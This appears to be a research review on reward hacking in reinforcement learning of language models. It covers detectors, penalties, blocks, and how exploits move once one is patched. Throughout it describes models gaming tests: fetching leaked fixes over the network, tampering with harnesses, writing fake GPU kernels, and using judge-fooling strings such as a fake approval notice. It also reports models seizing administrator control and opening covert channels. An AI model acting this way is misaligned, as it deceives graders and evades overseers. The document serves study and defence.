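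During training, Xiaomi audited transcripts offline for shortcuts that the hack agent had missed, and used the findings to tighten the environments further. For many of the coding tasks, a grading model also compared responses in groups of 16. When it found evidence that a passing response depended on an external or leaked answer, it set that response's reward to zero before the advantages were calculated.

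Suppose, for example, that a group contains four honest passes, two confirmed hacks and ten failures. Xiaomi's basic advantage is the reward minus the group average. Without the correction, the average is 0.375 and each hack has an advantage of +0.625. With it, the average falls to 0.25, so each hack has an advantage of −0.25 and each honest pass +0.75. If the group contains no honest passes, the correction makes every reward zero, so every advantage is also zero and training neither reinforces nor discourages the hacks.

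### The confirmed share of hacks

The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. This is the best published support for the view that maintained defences keep exploits rare in a large run, because Xiaomi had seen the same model family cheat before and trained on tasks that gave the models a real incentive to cheat.

Each training step used 1,568 problems with 16 responses each, or about 25,000 responses, so even 2% would be about 500 responses per step. Coding tasks made up 68% of the mix. If all the confirmed hacks came from them, 2% of all responses would be about 3% of the coding responses.

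The figure also depends on Xiaomi's own grader, so the logged rate could be low because exploits are rare or because the grader misses them. The grader looked for external or leaked answers, not for exploits such as a lookup table built from the visible tests. It also examined only groups in which some responses passed and others failed, so it would miss a group in which all 16 responses cheated successfully. The sampler removed such groups, so they would not have affected training. A more serious gap is that training fell back on the original advantages whenever the grader's output for a group was unusable, so a hack in that group kept its reward.

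Xiaomi did compare runs with and without this grader, on coding tasks only and with the smaller model. In separate audits, policies trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. This supports using a broad judge as well as narrow rules. But the grader also ranked passing solutions by quality, and that ranking may explain the difference better than the zero reward for hacks. All the defences operated together in the final run, so it is not clear how much each contributed to the 2%.

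### A penalised run at Anthropic

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a penalty for reward hacking could prevent misalignment, a more serious outcome than low-quality code. They taught a pretrained model about reward-hacking strategies through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to hack, and it also became more willing to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. In a baseline run that penalised the hacks, scores on the misalignment tests did not rise.

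The penalty was comparatively easy to target because the researchers had supplied the strategies and knew what to look for. The run shows that suppressing known exploits can prevent wider damage, but it provides little evidence about exploits that a policy discovers on its own.

MacDiarmid and colleagues list three effective measures: preventing hacking, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model may still learn to hack, but the habit no longer spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour. Inoculation can therefore help where a detector fails, so a developer does not have to rely on the penalty alone.

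### Three repairs to one grader

Maintenance can take several attempts. *Maco-RL*, which describes a system for training one agent on several kinds of task, reports that in an early run the policy copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at feature-development tasks, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. The repairs removed the version history, build files and duplicate source folders that had exposed the code, and protected the test files. The paper gives no rate after these repairs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

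They describe in more detail a separate problem with office tasks, where a language model did part of the grading and was too lenient about tool calls that the system could not parse. At step 93, one response earned the full reward of 1.0 although the parser had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office-task responses in the batch contained rejected calls, and the training reward collapsed.

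| Collapse or decline | Restart from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each malformed call, down to a minimum reward of 0 |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | Halve the response budget and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call |

After the third repair, training remained stable for 100 steps, until the last reported step, 270. The previous repairs had lasted 76 and 57 steps, so this run isn't long enough to rule out another failure. The episode is better evidence about maintenance than about displacement, because the malformed calls were a persistent fault rather than a search for new loopholes, and *Maco-RL* treats them separately from reward hacking.

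Each repair included a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, and the rollbacks discarded 60 steps of training in total. With a rollback, developers can restart from before the policy learned an unwanted behavior, so they don't have to train it out. Yudkowsky's programmers lose this option once they can no longer edit their AI. Rollback also depends on developers noticing the problem and having kept a clean checkpoint.

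### Checking a repair against the exploit and the reference

A repair may leave the exploit working, or it may reject honest solutions along with the exploit. Rajan therefore runs the reference solution and the exploit against each new test, and accepts the test only if the reference solution passes and the exploit fails.

Many plausible repairs fail this check. A language model wrote 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, and 65 of them (61.9%) rejected it. Some had simple bugs, such as a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. If developers added such a test to the verifier, honest work on that task would probably earn no reward, which would make any remaining exploit more attractive.

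A second language model, used as a judge, was a poor substitute for running the code. In a version of the pipeline that did not first try the tests on the reference solution, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only 1 of those repairs. Across four versions of the pipeline, running the code could settle 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit. Of these claims, 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference solution, and in 16 it accepted both the reference solution and the exploit.

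Rajan also found errors in his own pipeline. Some repair runs used a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the ones he had verified. The pipeline gave no warning. Developers who patch during training can make a similar mistake, and the log would still show the patch as added.

Repair worked much better with execution at every step. A later version of the pipeline produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes taken from the fine-tuning data described above. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

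A verified test still covers only the exploits that someone has found. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in 404 hours of engineering work. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found that 23 had exploits the maintainers had missed. He could write a valid test for each new exploit, so these were as fixable as the old ones.

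### Where the two arguments part

Much of this evidence fits both arguments, because a run with little cheating could also be the quiet period that Yudkowsky describes. The disagreement is over what happens as training continues.

Yudkowsky's argument predicts that when developers block one exploit, the model will find another, as happened in the training of the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. Defenders of detectors can accept that this happens sometimes and still expect honest work to replace most blocked exploits. When a new exploit does appear, Yudkowsky expects it to be the option most similar to the old one, while the argument from limited sampling predicts whichever exploit the policy already produces and gets rewarded for, even if it looks quite different.

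They also differ on whether patching ends. Xiaomi's hack agent eventually ran out of exploits, but a policy that keeps learning might not. Even then, detectors can keep cheating rare if developers revise them faster than their coverage falls.

Greater capability could make exploits rarer or more common. A more capable policy can solve more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it can also carry out longer exploits and find gaps that a weaker hack agent missed.

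## Exploits that moved after a block in coding agent training

The clearest published case of an exploit that moved during training comes from Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in early 2026, with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used at a time. The team used reinforcement learning to train a specialised copy to fix bugs in real software projects, then transferred that copy's skills to the released model (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026).

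### From the repository's history to the network

Some of the training tasks came from GitHub. Each of these reset a project to its state before a known fix and rewarded the agent if its own fix passed the tests. Git keeps later commits even after a project is reset to an earlier one, and earlier work had found that agents could list them with `git log --all` and copy the fix. The Qwen team therefore removed the future commits, along with the branches, tags and remotes that could lead to them.

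Later in training, agents began fetching the same fixes over the network. Some reconnected the project to GitHub with `git remote add`. Others downloaded its history again with `git clone` or `curl`, a general download tool. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported this behaviour before.

The team left the network on because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation, but it blocked any command that combined a repository link, such as a github.com address, with a network keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The agent then received a message explaining what was not allowed. After inspecting transcripts by hand, the team concluded that this rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

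The team also plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, for training with and without the blocker. The two curves measure different things, because a downloaded fix passes the tests as easily as an original one. A rising score without the blocker may mean that the model got better at finding existing fixes. With the blocker, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer tasks. The released model solved about 71% of the benchmark's problems, so strong results were possible under the restrictions.

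This sequence fits Yudkowsky's argument well. The new exploit had the same target as the old one, often used the same program, and appeared only as the model became more capable. But the team removed the history because of what other agents had done, and its account does not show that this policy ever copied a fix from it. Network retrieval may have been the policy's first successful exploit rather than a replacement for an earlier one.

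The case also supports the defenders of detectors, because a broader rule worked as far as the team could tell. The team does not state how many transcripts it read, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. The rule would also miss exploits like that of the MiMo-V2.6 policy, which installed a newer release of pytest to read the corrected source and needed neither a repository link nor any of the three keywords.

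Rogero (2026) cites the case as evidence that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating. The overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Rogero describes agents working around a block on GitHub actions, but in the Qwen team's account, the agents turned to GitHub after the team had cleaned the history, and the rule against GitHub commands came last.

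### How a block differs from a penalty

The Qwen rule was a block with feedback, so it is only indirect evidence about penalties. An agent whose command is refused can continue with the task and still earn the full reward. If it then fixes the bug honestly, GRPO reinforces the refused command along with the honest work. The block stops the exploit from working but may not make the agent less likely to attempt it, whereas a large enough penalty does reduce attempts.

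The feedback could also speed up displacement. A penalty changes the policy only through later updates, but an agent that reads a refusal can try another route on its next turn. It can just as easily go back to working on the bug, and the refusal may encourage that by making clear that the first route is not allowed.

False alarms do less harm under a block than under a penalty. An honest agent that wants to download a dependency from GitHub loses a turn and may have to find another source, but it doesn't lose reward for a correct solution. A broad rule is therefore easier to use, which may partly explain why the Qwen rule left agents so few close variants.

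### A monitor with a growing list of patterns

The Qwen team tested penalties in a later paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using another model, Qwen-Turbo, on similar tasks. The team had again removed future commits, and had also disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. It then used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour in the model's runs on the training data.

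| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate of these runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The overall pass rate was 60.0%. Agents still searched the history in a fifth of runs, although the later commits were gone, and those runs passed slightly less often than average. Agents retrieved the solution much more rarely, but the pass rate in those runs was 12 points above average. The team infers that cleaning the environments had made the known exploits less useful, while active retrieval still helped.

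That is plausible, but the pass rates cannot establish it. If agents cheat mainly on problems they cannot solve, cheating runs may pass less often than average even when cheating helps. The correlations between each behaviour and success were also weak, at most about 0.11 in either direction.

The team then added a monitor to the training that checked each run's commands, network access, file edits and final patch against a list of patterns, such as searching for the original pull request (the proposal that contained the fix) or looking up a commit's identifier. A match led to a token-level penalty, which lowers the reward for particular parts of a run.

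After each training interval, a reviewing agent read a sample of the current policy's runs, prioritizing those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then added to the list any new shortcut that kept recurring. The table below gives the results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. Its last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
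|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had a higher pass rate, by almost eight points in total and by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified. But more than half of its passes on SWE-bench Verified involved a monitored shortcut, and its performance without shortcuts fell sharply late in training.

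A run counts as clean here if the same monitor did not fire, so passes from an exploit outside the list would have raised the clean score. Part of the 20-point improvement could therefore come from the policy moving to such an exploit. The regular reviews make a large hidden shift less likely, because the reviewer examined passing runs first and a successful new exploit would be among them, though the reviewer could still miss it.

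The experiment did not compare the growing list with a fixed one, so it is unclear how much the updates contributed. The team doubts that a fixed check can last, arguing that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking and that verifiers have to be updated as the models they check change. Still, its results are some of the best evidence that a maintained penalty can suppress the retrieval of existing fixes.

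### Attempts when the obvious routes are shut

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a narrower block in *SWE-Master*. They disabled `git log` and `git show` in their training environments but kept the network on so that agents could install packages. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on teacher models' successful runs in these environments. It solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning and 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

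Unlike the Qwen rule, the early block stopped the teachers from using the two commands to find answers, so their examples could not teach the model to do this. By the argument from limited sampling, reinforcement learning should then have fewer such attempts to reinforce. But the block covers only those two commands. Agents could still use the network route that Qwen's agents used, or other Git commands that can read the same stored versions.

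*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) records many of those other commands. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects (the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM), with three runs per task. The container had no network access and no future commits in its history. Agents could read the code and propose a solution but could not edit anything.

Nearly every model tried to find the existing fix on at least some tasks. Agents looked for later commits on other branches and used `git fsck` or `git cat-file` to search Git's internal storage for versions that no branch pointed to. They also searched the rest of the disk for newer copies of the source code or hidden tests.

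In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing bug in a Linux network driver. It looked for installed kernel source, checked the original repository for later commits, searched for unreachable commits, tried to contact kernel.org and looked through Debian's package cache. When these attempts failed, it settled on its own plan. The model moved from one strategy to the next within a single run, with no training between attempts.

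Gui describes an escalation from ordinary commands to more specialised ones, but the order varied. On a video-decoder bug, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to download the current source code before it checked the repository for traces of newer commits. It then worked out the fix by analysing the code.

Some of the recorded behaviour may also be innocent. Gui's most severe category includes listing the system's installed headers and libraries, which a programmer might do for good reasons. Gui accepts that package searches on one build-system task were probably ordinary engineering.

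Gui attributes these shortcuts to training environments that leaked answers. The Qwen case makes this plausible, because retrieval grew during reinforcement learning there, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. The study measures propensity in a setting where no attempt could succeed, so exposure was zero. The same models might well exploit a leak in a less tightly sealed environment.

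Rogero reports a more serious case from OpenAI, based on an August 2026 conference talk. For more than two months, models in training exploited an internal software-management system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a system crash in early July. It revoked the access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

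This is stronger evidence of displacement than the Qwen case in one respect, because the models had used the old route before the patch. The new route was also close to the old one, since both ran through the same system. However, the exploit was a communication channel and not in itself a way to pass a test, so the reward for finding a replacement was less direct.

### GPU kernels that avoid the work

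Kernel generation provides several examples of narrow rules that miss variants of an exploit. A kernel is a small program that performs a calculation on a graphics processor (GPU). In a typical task, the policy receives a calculation written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster version in a GPU language such as Triton. The reward depends on correct output and often on speed. The policy can get the correct output by calling PyTorch, so developers also have to check that its own kernel performs the calculation.

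The developers of AutoTriton, an earlier model, gave zero reward to any code without `@triton.jit`, the marker that declares a Triton kernel. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the released model and still found hacking in about 10% of cases on the first level of KernelBench, a benchmark for writing kernels. In one such hack, the code declares a kernel with the required marker but never calls it. This is very close to having no kernel, but there is no hacking rate from before the rule to compare with the 10%.

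Liu and colleagues replaced the text rule with one that records which kernels run and rejects a program that runs none. Their policy then began writing a real kernel for a trivial step, such as a sum, and leaving the compute-heavy steps to PyTorch, which they call lazy optimization. The share of correct programs at least as fast as the PyTorch version kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

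The new rule may not have caused this shift. AutoTriton, trained without the rule, already had a similar gap on the benchmark's second level, where 30.6% of programs met the lower standard and 9.2% met the higher one. Liu and colleagues responded by changing the reward as well as the check. They used measurements of where a program spends its time to favour kernels that speed up the slow parts.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar sequence in training on kernels in CUDA, another GPU language. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference or inherited its method. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which wrote kernels for simple operations but left compute-heavy ones such as convolutions in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. The move from full to partial copying looks like displacement,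 but the model changed at the same time.

*Kevin* classifies partial copying as reward hacking, but Liu and colleagues treat lazy optimization as a separate problem because the kernel is real and the output is correct. The two projects would therefore count displaced exploits differently even if their policies behaved identically.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, 2026) found six kinds of hack. They reject code if no chain of references leads from the program's entry point to a kernel. The table compares this check with the two others, based on how each rule works.

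| Hack | Marker required | Kernel must be reachable | Kernel must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call PyTorch and write no kernel | caught | caught | caught |
| Write a kernel but never call it | missed | caught | caught |
| Put the kernel in a branch that never runs | missed | missed | caught |
| Run a kernel that only copies the output | missed | missed | missed |
| Add zeros or multiply by ones | missed | missed | missed |
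| Run a kernel and discard its result | missed | missed | missed |

Tehrani and colleagues do not give the order in which the hacks appeared, so their list does not establish that one replaced another. It does show that several easily written variants can pass even a check on whether a kernel runs. They therefore use GPT-5 as a second judge, with a label for hacks that fit none of the known categories. *TritonRL* (2025) warns that syntax checks also miss programs that delegate the computation, although Liu and colleagues consider its use of a language-model judge imprecise.

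Some kernel exploits can be fixed directly. In early training for *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated programs started work on extra CUDA streams (separate queues of GPU work) that the timer did not track. The programs appeared to finish while they were still running, which contributed to an apparent 18-fold overall speedup. The proposed fix makes the timer wait for all streams, so adding more no longer makes a program appear faster.

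In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained on search tasks learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which confused the language model that judged them. The developers added a general check on answer style, which prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. A successful run on these tasks needed only one action that changed anything, so the agent had far fewer ways to hide an exploit than a coding agent with a command line.

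## Which exploit training finds next

The Qwen and kernel teams learned which exploit came next only after it had appeared. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict it before training. They reason that GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples it and the verifier rewards it. The policy should therefore first learn whichever exploit earns the most rewards at the start, whether or not it resembles one that developers have already patched.

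### Rewards per training step

An exploit's exposure is its propensity (how often the policy produces it) multiplied by its false acceptance rate (how often the verifier rewards it). Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of times the exploit is rewarded per step. All exposures below are per step, and each step in the following example has 256 responses.

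| Exploit | Propensity | False acceptance rate | Rewards per step | Predicted to take hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | 6.1 | step 43 |
| B | 2% | 90% | 4.6 | step 58 |
| C | 0.3% | 100% | 0.8 | step 369 |

The last column uses a formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own runs. An exploit that starts with x rewards per step takes hold at about step 281/x^1.03, so halving x roughly doubles the number of steps before it takes hold.

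If a developer blocks A, training should find B next, about 15 steps later than it would have found A. The verifier always accepts C, but the policy rarely writes it. C's predicted step is past 300, the length of each run in the study, and its exposure is below 1.92, the lowest at which any exploit took hold in the main experiment. A developer who ranked the exploits by acceptance rate alone would have expected C first.

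Exposure is a possible measure of which exploit is nearest. It depends on the policy as much as on the verifier, so two models that face the same tests can have different nearest exploits. A working exploit usually passes automatic tests every time, so its false acceptance rate is close to 1, and the order in which training finds exploits then depends only on the policy's propensity to try each one.

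### Fourteen planted exploits and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a verifier, a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that trivial tricks, such as a lone opening brace or a string of gibberish, fool most verifiers of this kind. Lyu and colleagues took 13 kinds of exploit from that work and added another, an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

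Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of the 14 exploits. The researchers therefore introduced the exploits by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some answers replaced by exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions so that every exploit had each share once. The rotation varied how likely the policy was to use each exploit without changing each judge's acceptance rates.

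Before training, they tested each exploit against each judge on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each set of training problems. They then did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted exploits. An exploit counted as established when its share of the policy's test answers rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks, ten steps apart. Only wrong answers that the judge accepted counted towards this share.

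In all 12 runs where exploits took hold, the first exploit to do so had the highest exposure. It had the highest false acceptance rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, and in 5 runs it had neither. With the same judge, changing only the planted doses and the random seed could change which exploit came first.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over false acceptance rate in predicting which exploits take hold at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploit that took hold had a higher exposure than one that did not in 97% of comparisons, and a higher false acceptance rate in 94%. Much of the risk can therefore be estimated from the judge alone, but the order in which exploits take hold also depends on the policy.

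The 12 successes came from runs that started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not independent tests. Six additional runs are more convincing because each had its own starting policy. Each also had only two planted exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner from either propensity or acceptance rate. In one run, the policy produced a lone brace about 2.5% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. The policy produced "Thought process:" about 0.7% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 86% of problems. The brace came first, as exposure predicted. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs, and each winner arrived within the predicted range of steps, though always before the midpoint.

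A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was fine-tuned from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

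### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Exploits took hold in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No exploit took hold on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times in eight, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when few others in its group pass, which explains much of the difference. In a group of eight responses, that advantage is

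√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (The factor 7/8 appears because the training software uses the sample standard deviation.) In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems.

Rejections also matter, because their negative advantage makes the exploit less likely. On average, an exploit becomes more likely only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. Exploit A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, becomes more likely where the judge accepts 21% of responses overall, but slightly less likely where it accepts 64%. Lyu and colleagues account for this in a second score by subtracting the judge's overall acceptance rate from the exploit's. On the 24 runs with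 the main judges, this score separated the exploits that took hold from the others better than exposure did (99% of comparisons instead of 97%). It can also rank exploits differently, and would put B ahead of A on the easy problems.

Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, since the two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources. Models can also learn exploits quickly on easy tasks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an AI company's report on small experiments, describes a one-billion-parameter model that wrote short texts under constraints and received a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses by step 38 when the task was nearly impossible, by step 47 when the model had already mastered it, and by step 77 when it was moderately difficult.

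The two results can be reconciled because one exploit adds to an honest answer and the other replaces it. The model can add "silver" to a text that already meets every constraint and earn more reward. A lone brace takes the place of the answer, so it can never earn more reward than a correct one. By the same reasoning, a coding model has little to gain from an early exit on problems it can solve, but it can still gain from cheating a timer if faster programs earn more reward.

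### Four runs with one exploit masked

Lyu and colleagues imitated a patch by repeating four of the runs on hard problems with one exploit masked. A rule detected and rejected that exploit, so it never received any reward. They chose runs in which exposure and acceptance rate predicted different winning exploits after masking, and they recorded their predictions before training.

An exploit still took hold in all four runs. In two of them, the researchers masked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, but a different exploit had won originally, and it won again. Patching the judge's most obvious flaw would therefore have helped a developer little. In another run, they masked the exploit that had won against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, and the one with the next-highest exposure won instead. Exposure predicted all three results. The winners took hold at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with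 predictions of 55, 61 and 66.

The prediction failed in the run that masked the winning exploit with another judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Exposure predicted that the next winner would be a fake system notice telling the grader to approve the answer. The judge accepted this notice on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's responses overall. The notice therefore gained almost nothing over the average response, and its share stayed flat. The exploit ranked third by exposure came first instead. It claimed that the writer's "advanced algorithms" had found the answer correct.

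The second score explains the notice's failure but did not identify the winner either. Its top-ranked exploit was an unsupported claim that the answer was correct, and the actual winner ranked second. The two had nearly equal exposures, 2.15 and 2.04, so any prediction between them would have been uncertain. Acceptance rate alone gave the wrong prediction in all four masked runs.

Masking the winning exploit delayed the first exploit by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The researchers checked every ten steps, so these delays are only one and two checks long. The patch stopped the masked exploit from earning any reward, and another exploit replaced it almost immediately. This is controlled evidence of displacement, which the Qwen case could not provide because nobody repeated that run without the patch.

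But the delays were short largely because the exploits were planted. The predicted steps for the three successful runs correspond to exposures between 4 and 5, more than twice the lowest level at which an exploit took hold. A policy with 14 planted exploits has several replacements available at that level. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 would have been below 0.03, even if the judge had accepted every one. By the fitted formula, the delay depends on the gap between the blocked exploit and the next one. Blocking A when B is available adds a delay of about 15 steps, whereas blocking both leaves only C, which should not take hold within the run.

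### Later takeovers

Exposure before training predicts only which exploit the model learns first. In six runs the model later learned a second exploit, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first.

The group average explains this too. At the start, the judge accepts roughly one response in five on hard problems, so an exploit that it accepts 60% of the time is well above average. Once the policy produces A in most of its responses, the average approaches A's 60%. Then only exploits with a higher acceptance rate can gain, such as B at 90% and C at 100%, provided the policy still samples them.

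A second exploit can replace the first even when its initial exposure is low. In three of the two-exploit runs, the second exploit had an initial exposure between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level of 1.92. It took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit and had replaced it by step 300. In another run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first exploit remained.

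Displacement therefore does not require a patch. Takeovers also complicate patching mid-run, because once A has spread, the policy no longer has the propensities that developers measured before training. If they block A at that point, they need to sample the policy again to find out which exploit is likely to come next.

### Exploits that nobody planted

The experiment covers one small model, 300 training steps and 14 exploits that other researchers had published. Larger models may find exploits outside this list, and exposure cannot be used to rank an exploit that nobody has thought to measure. The three control runs, which had no planted exploits, produced no exploitation. The study thus shows that raising an exploit's propensity changes what training finds, but not how exploits arise.

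Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Countdown-Code*. Their policy receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the tests in another. It must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also rewrite either file. The researchers trained eight ordinary models in this environment by reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without any preparation, so planting is not always necessary.

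They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. Several models that had not cheated before began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did not start cheating. In a separate test with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples constant and varied the share of cheats. Cheating began earlier with shares of 10% and 20% than with 5%.

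No one had asked o4-mini to cheat, so the planting by Lyu and colleagues is less artificial than it may look.

The examples may also have influenced which exploit emerged. o4-mini had sometimes cheated by changing the test logic, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on its solutions, cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had seen no such examples and always changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. We would expect this difference if fine-tuning had made one exploit much more common. But the two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

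*Countdown-Code* also contains evidence that learning one exploit can make a quite different one more common. After both stages of training, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite a test file, the share of its passing HumanEval solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. HumanEval is a set of ordinary programming problems that the model had not trained on, and it typically cheated on them by hard-coding answers to visible tests. A measurement taken before training can therefore miss exploits that become more common because the policy has learned another one.

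The effect also worked in the other direction when the researchers penalized file tampering during training, and the share on HumanEval fell to 15% at the largest penalty. This partly answers Armstrong's question about whether an AI can learn a general rule from patches, since a penalty for one exploit reduced another that it did not cover. The conditions were favourable, however. Cheating in the training environment required changing one of the two files, and a simple comparison of the files caught every case, so no unflagged exploit earned rewards that would have taught the policy a narrower rule.

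### Predicting when cheating will dominate

Exposure compares exploits within one run. Propensity is much less informative for comparing different runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two models on programming problems in 325 runs and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheat. A model that cheated more before training sometimes reached onset later than one that cheated less. Even with the same starting model, onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem.

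Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores, for each problem, the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else. At each step, it draws responses from these probabilities and updates them with GRPO's scoring. It also estimates how much rewarding a cheat on one problem raises the chance of cheating on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when cheating would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups.

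The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator also ranked the set-ups by risk more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five-run estimates. One set-up has zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step as their value. Without it, the simulator's average error is about 13%.

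Some of the patterns fit the exposure account. Onset came sooner with more responses per problem, as expected if more samples mean more rewarded exploits. It also came sooner when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct responses compete with the exploits. Orders that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator's help delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

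Each environment had a single deliberate loophole, so *SimHack* predicts when cheating will dominate but not which exploit will come next. One environment, which gave full reward to any program that passed the examples in the problem statement, offers a hint about which exploit that might be. At first, flawed programs that happened to pass were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated. This may be because a flawed method passes the examples only on some problems, whereas correctly copied answers always pass.

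*CATCH* (2026), a testbed for coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, supports two parts of the account. According to Lyu and colleagues' summary, a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

An exploit can also spread because it accompanies good answers, which exposure does not account for. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model judge one artificial preference at a time, such as for certain words or for self-praise. They measured whether the preferred feature appeared more often in successful or unsuccessful responses early in training. Features that were about as common in both took hold earliest, at steps 68 to 116. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful responses and took hold only after step 450. Two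 of the eight combinations of task and preference never led to hacking, and Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the preferred feature was rare.

Coding exploits can also spread this way, because when a response contains both a correct solution and an edited test file, GRPO reinforces both. A false acceptance rate measured on worthless answers would not reveal this.

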